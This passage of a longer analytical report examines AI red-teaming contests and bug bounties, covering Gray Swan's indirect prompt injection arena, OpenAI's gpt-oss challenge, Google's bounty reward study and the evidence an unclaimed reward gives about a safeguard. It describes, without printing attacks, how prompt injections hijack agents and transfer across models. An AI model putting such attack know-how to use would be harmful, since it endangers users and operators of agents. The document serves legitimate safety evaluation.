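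Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a $300,000 contest on indirect prompt injection, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It scheduled new scenarios weekly until 2 November. Gray Swan's *Latest News* calls this the "largest-ever prize pool". It is the largest for the Arena, but OpenAI offered $500,000 for its own contest a year earlier.

The choice of target matters more than the size of the fund. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the contest's targets as "production agent harnesses", the software operators use to give a model tools and instructions. Fredrikson also told Kahn that the models on the public Arena have their guardrails on. Gray Swan tests models without guardrails in private arenas, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. A break in the 2026 contest should therefore be better evidence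 against a claim about a product than most earlier breaks.

### OpenAI's open-weight challenge

OpenAI paid for written reports rather than for the number of successful attacks. On 5 August 2025 it released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and launched a contest to find flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. It offered ten prizes of $50,000 each, and the judges included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

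*Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from MCML, a German research centre whose team made the top 20, reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries. With 600 entries, the prize money averaged $833 per entry, enough to pay for about 14 hours of work at $60 an hour, and about 59 in 60 entries earned nothing. A serious report would probably take longer than that to prepare, so many entrants must have been overconfident or wanted something besides money, such as recognition or a job.

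An open-weight model is unusually easy for outsiders to check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, runs on most laptops with 16GB of memory, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Outsiders can test it without an account or permission from OpenAI, and can test the identical model again years later. Open weights also make flaws hard to repair, because OpenAI can train a better successor but can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

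The findings can still matter for products that OpenAI controls. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes a closing symposium where prize-winners and runners-up presented their work. By studying the free model on their own computers, the researchers on one project had found a way around its rules that also worked on o4-mini, a closed commercial model from OpenAI.

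Weedon (2025) points out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that the contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. As with the jailbreak bounties, someone who showed that a well-known attack still worked was unlikely to be paid.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Gray Swan's contests pay out their prize money whether the failures are serious or trivial. In the Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022–23, payment depended on how serious the failures were. That contest paid for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, rather than for failures of safeguards. The organisers hoped to learn about such tasks before the failures caused harm.

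*Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest with up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. Entrants submitted a set of test questions, results from several sizes of GPT-3 and an argument for why the task mattered. Prizes depended on how strong and important the results were. Eleven tasks won third prizes and none won a higher prize, so the contest awarded about $55,000 of a possible $250,000.

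The organisers set a bar in advance instead of paying by rank, so the size of the award showed how serious the judges thought the result was. If they had paid by rank, the best of these entries would have won $100,000, and readers might reasonably have taken it for a major discovery. Later work supports the judges' caution. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that, with larger models, performance on six of the eleven winning tasks stopped falling and began to improve.

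A standard as vague as "important" makes it hard for entrants to estimate their chances of meeting it. The contest reduced this problem by running two rounds. First-round entrants received reviewers' comments and results on other models, and could then improve and resubmit their work. A contest on safeguards could do the same, and could also set a more precise standard for its top prize, for instance by requiring a failure that contradicts a specific published claim.

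### Where contests give good evidence

Contests are useful for comparing models. In the round that Dziemian and colleagues describe, entrants didn't know which model they were attacking, and the menu listed the models in a random order for each person. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. The researchers found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate, so the large gap in success rates between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably reflects differences between the models rather than how many people attacked each one.

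The 2025 rates roughly show how many attempts each new break took, because a second break of the same behaviour on the same model earned nothing. Entrants needed about 68 attempts per break for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, the most robust model, compared with 15 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A customer choosing between models could use that difference even without knowing how often attacks happen in practice.

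However, Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models at the request of the companies that made them, so buyers can't tell which products they were. Attacks on these seven models succeeded between 2.99% and 4.64% of the time, so none was among the best or the worst.

Contests also reveal weaknesses that many models share. One attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but no attack that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. Someone who breaks the strongest model has therefore probably broken the other models too, and a bounty limited to one company's product would not have shown this.

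The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse that contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests complement fixed tests because real attackers keep adapting to new defences. For the same reason, a contest's result goes out of date as soon as attackers adapt again.

### Why a contest result says little about a live product

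Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off the filters they normally apply, so the models in the contest differed somewhat from the products customers use. Removing the filters makes sense for comparing the models themselves, but a company's safety claim usually covers the model and its filters together. Entrants could also see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, unlike most real attackers. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack, and warn against reading them as measures of security in live use.

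The contest tested each attack once, and an attack that worked the first time didn't always work again on the same model. This matters little for a comparison based on thousands of attempts, but a good deal for someone who wants to use a single successful attack to show that an operator's claim is false.

Time is a bigger problem, as it is for short bounty campaigns. Gray Swan now repeats the indirect-injection contest, and Reflection's report lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. But Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios as well as the latest models in each round. If the success rate falls from one round to the next, the models may have improved or the scenarios may have become harder. Reusing a few secret scenarios in every round would help to separate these explanations.

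The saved attacks may be more useful for catching degraded safeguards than the contests themselves. Researchers kept 4,700 attacks from the 2025 contest and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not taken part. A single attempt produced violations for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and ten attempts brought most models close to 100%. The paper reports a computing cost of around $1,000 for its tests of how attacks carry over between models. Repeating such a test after every update would cost far less than a new contest and would show whether a defence had stopped working.

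If old attacks succeed again, the safeguard has weakened. But their failure doesn't show that the safeguard still works, because the operator may have trained the model on those attacks, and a new one might still get through.

### What sponsors do with the results

Sponsors receive the attacks, which are worth more to them than the rankings. After the 2025 contest, the sponsoring companies received the full set. Gray Swan shared attacks from the later contest more selectively. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that companies received attacks on their own models and on open-weight models to train defences, while Gray Swan kept the rest for future tests. The UK and US government institutes received all the attacks. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had not worked on any closed model.

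It is much harder to find out whether the companies fixed what the entrants found. The published results don't show whether individual breaks were fixed, and Gray Swan's rules didn't require sponsors to report fixes. There is indirect evidence of improvement. When researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, though Google could have made that improvement without seeing the contest's data. Fredrikson told Kahn that the leading companies' models had become substantially more robust since 2024, when skilled entrants could usually jailbreak even the best ones within about a day. Those companies are Gray Swan's customers, but the claim is plausible.

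Training on a large collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a fix either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated many times. Contests that pay by the number of successes are especially likely to produce this repetition, because an entrant with one good method earns most by reusing it everywhere. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but the set they kept for testing still contained a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by a single entrant.

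Companies may also depend less on contests to find flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated red-teamer that the company trained to find weaknesses before wider deployment, partly because its existing methods could not keep up with its models. A system like this can attack every new version at any time. But its operator controls it and chooses which results to publish, so customers who doubt a safety claim would still need an outsider to test it.

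## How the size and rules of rewards change what is found

OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak in July 2026, but it also changed other terms and kept the findings confidential, so outsiders can't tell what effect the larger reward had. The best evidence on how finders respond to higher rewards comes from bounties for ordinary software bugs, particularly one large increase at Google.

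### Google's increase of July 2024

Google runs separate bounty programmes for different groups of products. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) analysed the company's internal records of these programmes. All six authors list a Google affiliation.

Google had barely changed the rewards in its main programme since 2013. In July 2024 it raised the maximum for bugs in its most sensitive systems (Tier 0) from $31,337 to $101,010. It did not change the rewards for its least sensitive systems (Tier 3).

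The researchers group the main programme with a cloud programme that split off from it in October 2024, and call the two together the "treated" programme. From January 2023 to December 2024, it received 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 people. They compared it with two programmes whose rewards had not changed, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software. These received 367 vulnerabilities from 199 people. The researchers left out bugs from special grants and live events.

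The simplest method compares monthly averages. The treated programme received 35.4 bugs a month before the increase and 48.3 after it, a rise of about 37%, while bugs in the untreated programmes rose by 11%. Chance alone would rarely produce a rise as large as 37% (*p* = 0.007), but a trend that began before July could produce one.

To deal with that problem, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design. It fits one line to the months before the change and another to the months after it:

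*Y* = α + β₀*T* + β₁*D* + β₂*DT* + ε

*Y* is the number of bugs in a month, *T* counts months from July 2024, *D* is 0 before the increase and 1 from then on, and ε is noise. β₁ measures the jump in July. β₂ measures the change in slope, which would show a slower response, since a serious bug can take months to find.

For all bugs together, the estimated jump was 10 a month, with a 95% interval of −8 to 28. The estimated change in slope was no more certain. The total rose, but there is no firm evidence that the rewards caused the rise. The overall rise disappeared when the researchers excluded cloud bugs, which had made up about 40% of the main programme's total.

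Reports of the most valuable bugs increased much more. Tier 0 bugs went from about one every three months to more than three a month, with an estimated jump of 2.3 a month in July (*p* = 0.028). The researchers consider this the closest they have to causal evidence. Reports that Google's reviewers marked "high merit" (exceptional quality) went from 27 in the 18 months before the reward increase to 28 in the six months after it. Their estimated jump was 4 a month, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.067). Both kinds still rose when the researchers excluded the cloud bugs.

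### Elasticities and their wide intervals

Elasticity measures how strongly findings respond to pay:

η = (percentage change in bugs per month) / (percentage change in average reward)

An elasticity of 1 means doubling the pay doubles the findings. Wang and colleagues used the average reward Google paid per bug, which is well below the advertised maximum.

| Kind of bug | Bugs a month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
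|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | 0.3 → 3.3 | up by about 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The monthly counts and the Tier 0 pay rise are calculated from other figures in the study. The categories overlap because tier describes the system under attack, severity the attack, and merit the report.

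Only the Tier 0 interval lies entirely above 1. High-merit reports may have grown several times faster than pay or only about a third as fast, and the difference matters to an operator deciding whether to raise rewards again.

The Tier 0 estimate is so uncertain because it rests on about six bugs before the increase and 20 after. If Google had happened to receive nine bugs in the earlier period, at the same average pay, the elasticity would have been about 4.6. With three, it would have been about 15.

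Some of the increase could also come from reviewers sorting bugs into different tiers after Google raised its rewards. Google reorganised its reward table at the same time, and the table from May 2024 had no column called Tier 0. The share of bugs in Tier 2 fell by 52%, which fits either relabelling or a shift of effort towards the better-paid targets.

Average pay is also an imperfect measure of the incentive, because it depends partly on what people find. It rose by 76% in the programmes whose rewards Google had not changed.

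The researchers chose a quiet period to study and knew of no major reward changes at competing programmes, but they could not check every competitor or the brokers who buy software flaws, often for far more than a bounty pays. New code also creates new bugs, and publicity for the separate cloud programme may have attracted people in October. The direction of the result for valuable bugs is fairly convincing, but a figure like 7.24 is too uncertain to use in budgeting.

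### Who found the additional bugs

Much of the increase in valuable bugs came from people who had reported to Google before. They found a larger share of the Tier 0 and high-merit bugs after rewards rose than in earlier six-month periods, which suggests that many of them could have found such bugs earlier but had better uses for their time.

Newcomers contributed too. The number arriving each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive in their first six months. Wang and colleagues checked that no single outlier explained the result, and found that none of the most productive newcomers had moved from Google's other programmes.

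The researchers Google gained may have moved from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained. *Hacking for Good*, a Stanford thesis based on data from the bounty platform HackerOne, found that new programmes reduced the number of reports that existing ones received.

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing finders into professionals, who earn a large part of their income from bugs, and incidental finders, who come across a bug while using a product. Incidental finders need a reward large enough to make writing the report worthwhile, but raising it further changes little. Professionals compare programmes and choose the ones where they earn the most for their time.

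### The cost of one more finding

By the same figures, each additional high-merit bug cost Google about $16,800. Before the increase, Google paid about $7,600 a month for 1.50 of these bugs, at $5,064 each. Afterwards it paid about $60,700 a month for 4.67, at $13,017 each. The extra $53,100 a month therefore bought 3.17 more bugs.

That is more than the new reward, because Google also paid the higher rate for the 1.5 bugs a month that it would presumably have received anyway. For a small increase in a reward *R*, the cost of one more finding is

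*R* × (1 + 1/η)

At an elasticity of 1, an additional finding costs twice the reward. At 0.2, it costs six times the reward, and most of that is extra pay for findings that would have come in at the old reward. The elasticity for high-merit bugs is uncertain. If Google raised rewards slightly from the new level, one more high-merit bug would cost about $15,400 at the top of the elasticity interval and about $49,000 at the bottom.

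The same calculation gives about $17,100 for each additional high-severity bug and about $11,500 for each additional bug of any kind. But Google raised rewards for many kinds of bug at once and spent about $148,000 more a month. Dividing all of that spending by the number of additional high-merit bugs gives nearly $47,000 each. These estimates assume that the higher rewards caused the whole rise in bugs reported, and they leave out the staff time needed to check reports.

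Higher rewards may also become less effective once finders have reported the easier valuable bugs. Tier 0 and high-merit reports tapered off in late 2025. By then other companies had raised their rewards and AI tools had become common, so the researchers could not isolate the cause.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) predicts this kind of decline. It found that the chance of finding another bug in the same programme falls faster than rewards can reasonably rise, which gives finders a strong reason to switch to newly launched programmes.

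### Earlier research on payment rules

Most other research on bounty payments predates AI tools that can find bugs, so its figures are historical. It still helps explain why money alone has limited effects.

The Stanford thesis estimated a median elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2, close to Google's figure for all bugs. It isolated the effect of pay using instrumental variables, a method that relies on changes in pay unconnected to other differences between programmes. Sridhar and Ng (2021) published a journal article under the same title. Ng worked at HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in bounties.

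Programmes usually pay only the first person to report a bug. This rule saves money, but it weakens the effect of a higher reward because new entrants reduce everyone's chance of being first. Suppose four people search for the same failure, each with a 20% chance of finding it, and the first to report it receives $25,000. Each earns $3,690 on average. If the operator doubles the reward and six more people join, the average rises only to $4,463. The operator still benefits, because the chance that somebody finds the failure rises from 59% to 89%.

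*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) proves that when searchers differ in ability, a winner-takes-all prize gives the best chance of finding the object, but it isn't always the best choice for whoever is paying.

Another way to attract searchers is to plant a bug and pay for that as well. In the model in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024), each of *n* people searches only if the cost to them is low enough, and *F* is the probability that a given person searches. If a searcher has a chance *q* of finding a particular real bug, the chance that at least one person finds it is

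1 − (1 − *qF*)ⁿ

If there are 50 people and each one who searches has a 5% chance of finding the bug (*q*), raising the share expected to search (*F*) from 20% to 40% raises the chance of discovery from about 40% to 64%. A planted bug is useful only because it persuades more people to search, so under the model it is best to plant at most one and make it as simple as possible. An operator could do this in a test version of an AI safeguard, but deliberately adding a hole to a live one would be hard to justify.

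Starting in 2019, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues had 56 finders list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24 (*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, 2023). Money was the most important benefit, closely followed by learning. Under their statistical model, a finder would rank money above learning about 53% of the time, and above reputation about 80% of the time.

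Scope mattered more to finders than reward when they chose between programmes. Most of those interviewed preferred a wide scope because it gave them more places to look. Seven said they couldn't predict their earnings well from the published reward table, because their earnings depended heavily on how many bugs they could find.

Minimum and maximum rewards appealed to different people. Three interviewees who specialised in serious bugs wanted large rewards for those and cared less about the rest. Three others looked mainly at the rewards for low- and medium-severity bugs, because they thought they were unlikely to find anything critical. If the same is true of AI safeguards, raising the top reward will do little to get ordinary users to report everyday failures.

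Slow or missing replies were rated the worst problem, followed by responses that disappointed the finder, such as a lower reward than expected. Duplicates, or reports of bugs that had already been reported, came fourth. Some interviewees blamed duplicates on companies that took too long to fix known bugs, and four said it helped when the company added finders to the original report, because they could then see that it existed. Google's rules also allow it to close a report without treating it as a new bug if its own staff found the problem first.

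Better replies and faster payment might increase reports at less cost than higher rewards. However, Akgul and colleagues measured stated preferences and did not test whether finders submitted more reports when a company improved its replies or paid faster.

### How Google and OpenAI changed their rewards in 2026

By early May 2026 Google had redesigned its Android and Chrome bounties in response to AI tools. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google raised the top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million, for taking lasting control of a security chip in Pixel phones without any action by the user. Google now focuses the Android programme on flaws that affect users most and on kinds that AI tools struggle to find.

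Most Chrome rewards went down, some to a tenth of what they were. A memory-safety bug, a common kind of programming error, now earns $500 before multipliers. A complete attack on the browser can still earn $250,000.

Google says it changed its bug bounty rules because AI has made long write-ups effortless (Paganini, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). It now pays for "concrete proof that a bug exists", preferably in a short report, and in the Android programme it also rewards proposed repairs. It expects to spend more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

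The split makes economic sense. When AI makes a certain kind of bug cheaper to find, a smaller reward is enough to make the search worthwhile. When a bug still takes an expert months to find, the operator has to offer enough to pay for that time.

Google also offers rewards at short, invitation-only live events. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists four, which together produced over 380 reports and more than $2.9 million in rewards, about a sixth of the year's total payout. The first event devoted to AI, held in Tokyo, produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or roughly $5,700 a report. Rewards at a cloud event averaged about $12,300 a report.

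In November 2026, OpenAI raised rewards in its security bounty, which is separate from its programmes for jailbreaks and other safety failures. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI now pays a range of rewards for each level of severity from medium to critical, and that the middle of the range is, on average, over four times what it was. The highest base reward stayed at $100,000; OpenAI had raised it from $20,000 in March 2025 (*Security on the Path to AGI*). Most of the new money therefore goes to findings that earn less than the top reward.

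Google's results suggest that raising rewards could be an expensive way to get more reports. If OpenAI's average payment quadrupled and the elasticity were 0.24, as it was for Google's high-severity bugs, findings would rise by 72% and spending would be almost seven times as high. OpenAI may still think that worthwhile, since a serious breach could cost far more.

OpenAI's new rules also include bonuses for high-quality reports and a five-tier loyalty programme that pays larger bonuses to finders at higher tiers. The loyalty bonuses may keep veterans searching, but they offer less to skilled newcomers, who accounted for a significant part of Google's gain. Short campaigns with their own bonus pools will reward people who test newly launched features.

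OpenAI applied the new reward ranges to reports still waiting for a decision, and promised to pay the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. This is fair to recent finders and gives people less reason to hold back a report when they expect an increase.

The increase in security rewards could draw some professionals away from looking for safety failures, if they respond as Google's veterans did. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty pays at most $7,500, according to Quinn at the news site Digit. Someone who can take control of an AI agent may also be able to find ordinary security holes in the same product.

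### What should apply to AI safeguards

The division between professionals and incidental finders probably applies to AI as well. In the prompt-injection contest described earlier, 50 people carried out about 88% of the successful attacks. An operator that wants difficult failures found should therefore raise rewards only for those failures, and expect the money to attract a few very good people.

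Anyone can enter Google's programme, but a skilled newcomer attracted by a higher reward for biology jailbreaks must first apply and may be rejected. Few people know enough about both biology and attacking models, so the response to a higher reward could be much smaller than Google's. The non-disclosure agreements also remove one of the main benefits that finders reported to Akgul and colleagues, since 18 of the 24 interviewees learned from other people's published reports.

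Google's elasticities don't apply directly to jailbreaks, because jailbreaks are harder to count. Google's engineers can usually trace two reports to the same faulty code and count them as one bug. Two jailbreaks with different wording may exploit the same weakness in a model without anyone knowing. An operator that counts every wording as a new jailbreak will record a larger response to a reward increase than one that groups similar attacks.

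Repaired software bugs usually stay repaired, so finders gradually run out of easy ones. But a new AI model can bring back old failures or introduce new ones, so higher rewards might keep producing findings for longer than they did at Google.

Frequent updates would also make the effect harder to measure. A before-and-after comparison works only if the target stays much the same, and an operator that raises its rewards in the month it releases a model cannot tell which change produced the extra reports. It could instead randomly assign higher and lower rewards to comparable safeguards on one model during the same weeks. Even this would overstate the effect if finders moved from the safeguards with lower rewards to those with higher ones.

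AI operators could borrow a practice from software bounties and pay for old jailbreaks that work again, which would suit degraded safeguards especially well. Some finders told Akgul and colleagues that, when estimating what a programme would pay, they considered the chance of a second payment for bypassing the company's patch for a bug. Suppose a finder can rerun a saved collection of jailbreaks after a model update for $80 in time and computing, with a 5% chance that one works and earns a payment. A reward above $1,600 would make the test worthwhile. If the operator paid only for new techniques, no reward would be large enough, because the finder would have no chance of receiving it.

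## What an unclaimed reward shows

A reward that isn't worth anyone's time goes unclaimed whether or not the safeguard works. An unclaimed reward can therefore mean either that the safeguard works or that too few capable people looked for failures.

Cryptographers debated what an unclaimed prize shows long before AI bounties existed. Schneier (1998), in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, argued that an unclaimed prize for breaking a product does not show that the product is secure, partly because nobody controls how the entrants analyse it and the prizes are rarely a good incentive. A mailing-list reply, *Re* (1998), added that someone who breaks the product may keep quiet, because the break could be worth much more once the product is on sale.

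A reward can go unclaimed for years despite a real flaw, as happened with the mail program qmail. Its developer, Bernstein, offered $500 in March 1997 to the first person to publish a security hole in it, but excluded problems that originate outside qmail (*The qmail security guarantee*). In 2005 Georgi Guninski reported three vulnerabilities, and Bernstein replied that nobody could exploit them in a default installation. Fifteen years later, researchers at the security company Qualys did so, according to Help Net Security's *Vulnerability in Qmail mail transport agent allows RCE* (2020). Bernstein still did not pay. He attributed the vulnerability to the operating system's startup scripts, according to Qualys' *Re* (2020), an email to Guninski.

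Anthropic made a similar distinction when it tested its prototype filters. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but the company traced the result to an error in how it had deployed the filters and did not count it as a failure of the filters themselves. If Anthropic had not disclosed this, outsiders could not have known that the clean record depended on a decision about what was in scope.

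### How far silence should change a belief

Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a flaw exists, and *d* the chance that the search would have produced an accepted report if it did. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flaw after silence is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

If there is an even chance that a flaw exists, an unclaimed reward lowers that chance only to about 44% when the search would find the flaw one time in five, but to about 9% when it would find it nine times in ten. Someone who was 90% sure of a flaw beforehand should still put the chance at 47% after the better search finds nothing.

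The value of *d* depends on finders' willingness to report a flaw as well as their skill at finding it. Suppose finders would discover the flaw nine times in ten, but a third of those times they would sell it or keep it for themselves. Then *d* is 60%, and if no one reports a flaw, there is still a 29% chance that one exists. An operator that rejects valid reports also lowers *d*.

People can also be badly wrong about *d*. After an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, searchers listened for the beacons on its flight recorders and heard nothing, which seemed to rule out the area where the wreck lay. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) reports that the crash had probably damaged the beacons. The analysts concluded that they should have allowed for beacon failure in their calculation from the start. Similarly, suppose there is a 50% chance that a bounty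 drew a good search (*d* = 90%) and a 50% chance that no capable person took part (*d* = 0). The average *d* is 45%, so an unclaimed reward lowers a 50% prior probability of a failure only to 35%.

Skilled testers have eventually broken most AI safeguards they have tried, so it may be more useful to ask whether a safeguard is strong enough than whether it has any flaw. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore compares how often a search would succeed against an unacceptable model (*q*₁) and an acceptable one (*q*₀). If no one claims the reward, the odds that the model is unacceptable are multiplied by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). Suppose the model was initially 50% likely to be unacceptable. If the success rates are 90% and 10%, that probability falls to 10%. If they are 90% and 85%, it falls only to 40%, because the search would probably have succeeded against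 either kind of model.

### Estimating how good the search was

Hours and attempts are the easiest things to record. In the prototype test, Anthropic estimated hours from usage logs and checked them against a survey that paid $50 per response, regardless of the hours reported. Its central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic also paid about $92,000 for jailbreak reports, though none of the reported jailbreaks got the model to answer all ten questions. Those partial successes are better evidence of a serious search than the hours alone.

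Attempts are easy to overcount. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. By that standard, the prototype test had at most 183 trials, one for each active participant. If all 183 were independent, their failure would put the chance that another similar person succeeds below about 1.6%, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, about 16 out of 1,000 such attackers would succeed.

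Developers can also measure a safeguard's strength by the time and money needed to get past it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes recording how long red-teamers take to get each harmful request answered. Its hypothetical developer also runs a jailbreak bounty and buys jailbreaks on the black market if their price falls to what a novice attacker might pay. A high black-market price would be some evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find, even if nobody reports one to the bounty.

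Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish, uses the overlap between two independent searches to estimate how much they missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 of these were found by both. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, so its detection rate is about two-thirds, and the total is about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams found 25 different flaws, which leaves about five undiscovered.

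This method needs some findings, so it can't assess a search that found nothing. It could still help when an operator has received many minor reports but nobody has won the top reward. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for fuzzing, which feeds a program automatically generated inputs, because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause and the searches aren't independent. Jailbreaks have both problems. Finders who learn from the same published attacks will report too many of the same failures, which makes the search look more complete than it was.

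*STADS* (2018) borrows another method from ecology, the Good-Turing estimate, which needs only one search. If 2,000 automated tests produce 30 kinds of behaviour that appear exactly once, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 30/2,000, or 1.5%. The estimate covers only what that testing tool could produce, so it is a poor guide to what a person with a new approach might find.

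Planting known faults is the most direct way to measure detection. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this practice in software, where a team inserts vulnerabilities to see how many its testers find. If finders catch seven out of ten planted faults, the estimated detection rate is 70%. If they report no real flaws, a 50% prior probability that one exists falls to 23%. With only ten planted faults, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 35% to 93%, so the updated probability could be anywhere from 6% to 39%.

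The planted faults must be about as hard to find as real ones, and incidental signs must not reveal them. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a test in which the AI model GPT-6 Astra looked for flaws that researchers had planted in medical prediction models. The researchers checked that flawed models returned answers in the same form as clean ones, and recorded every query to see whether GPT-6 Astra had tried to look inside the software instead of testing it. An operator could do something similar by giving some finders a copy of its model with a deliberately weakened filter, without telling them which copy they had.

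### Artificial bugs as an incentive

Planted bugs can also attract finders, as in the model described earlier from *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, by Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske. In the model, people know their own search costs but not anyone else's, and the sponsor has a fixed budget. Everyone who searches has the same chance of finding a given bug, and if several people find it, one of them, chosen at random, wins the prize.

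One of their examples has two potential finders, with search costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. A real bug has a 50% chance of existing, and each searcher has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. With a budget of 0.5 and no planted bug, each person has about a 12% chance of searching. This rises to about 22% if the sponsor moves part of the budget to a planted bug that every searcher is certain to find. If a real bug exists, the chance that someone finds it rises from 12% to 21%. Expected payments more than triple, but the sponsor still gains overall because it values the real bug at 2. With a budget above 16/17 (about 0.94), the planted bug would no longer help.

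The planted bug also makes an unclaimed reward easier to interpret. If nobody reports the planted bug, nobody searched, and the chance of a real bug stays at 50%. If somebody reports it but nobody reports a real one, the chance falls to 32%. A planted bug this easy shows whether people searched, but not whether they could find a difficult bug. The sponsor would also need to plant harder bugs to test that, but those attract fewer people.

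The sponsor must also be able to prove that it planted the bug before the search began. Otherwise, it could claim that an embarrassing real flaw was planted. The paper suggests a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that the sponsor publishes before the search and opens afterwards. A notary could also provide this proof.

Opening a bounty to everyone does not ensure that enough people will search. Gersbach and colleagues prove that even an unlimited crowd may miss what it is looking for if searching is costly for everyone, and that inviting more people can lower the chance of success. Suppose the cheapest search costs $2,600, a flaw has a 50% chance of existing, and each searcher has a 20% chance of finding it if it does. With a reward of $25,000, even someone with no rivals can expect only $2,500, so nobody searches. With $50,000, about seven people search, however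 large the crowd, and they have a 77% chance of finding a flaw if it exists. If nobody reports one, there is still an 18% chance that it exists.

One remedy is to pay some experts for their time. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) finds that this can make a bounty more efficient, although fewer volunteers take part. Paying experts for their time also lets the operator report a known minimum of effort.

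Silence can also discourage further searching. *The Dark Side of Transparency* (Mayskaya and Nikandrova, 2023) models journalists who compete to report a damaging story and grow more doubtful that it exists as time passes without a report. Suppose they start with a 50% belief that the story exists and give up at 20%. However many journalists there are, silence can't lower their belief much below 20%, because by then they have all stopped looking. The same would apply to finders who know that a reward has gone unclaimed for months.

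### Standing bounties and periodic campaigns

Even a very good search says nothing about a safeguard that fails the following week. What matters then is how quickly somebody notices.

In a standing bounty, suppose finders arrive at random at a rate of λ per month and each has a chance *s* of detecting the failure. The expected delay is 1/(λ*s*) months. If the operator instead holds a short campaign every *T* months, and each campaign has a chance *d* of detecting the failure, the expected delay is

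*T* × (1/*d* − 1/2)

If a failure appears at a random time, the next campaign comes, on average, half the interval between campaigns later. Each campaign that misses the failure delays its discovery by another full interval. The table compares four finders every month with 24 finders every six months, which gives the same total number of searches.

| Chance that each finder detects the failure | Standing bounty: average delay | Chance that one campaign detects it | Campaigns: average delay |
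|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 months | 21% | 25 months |
| 5% | 5 months | 71% | 5.5 months |
| 25% | 1 month | 99.9% | 3 months |

The gap between campaigns accounts for nearly all of the delay when detection is easy, but it hardly matters when detection is difficult, because most of the delay then comes from failed searches. An operator should therefore keep a standing reward for failures that many people could notice, such as an old jailbreak that works again. For failures that are hard to detect, it should choose whichever scheme attracts more skilled people. If a campaign drew 48 people instead of 24, the delay in the middle row would fall to 3.6 months.

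A long silence under a standing bounty also offers only limited reassurance. Suppose a safeguard has a 5% chance of degrading each month, and finders have a 20% chance each month of detecting the failure once it occurs, as in the middle row. After a long period without reports, the chance that the safeguard has already degraded settles at about 5/20, or 25%, and another year without a report would not lower it.

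### Finders move on to new programmes

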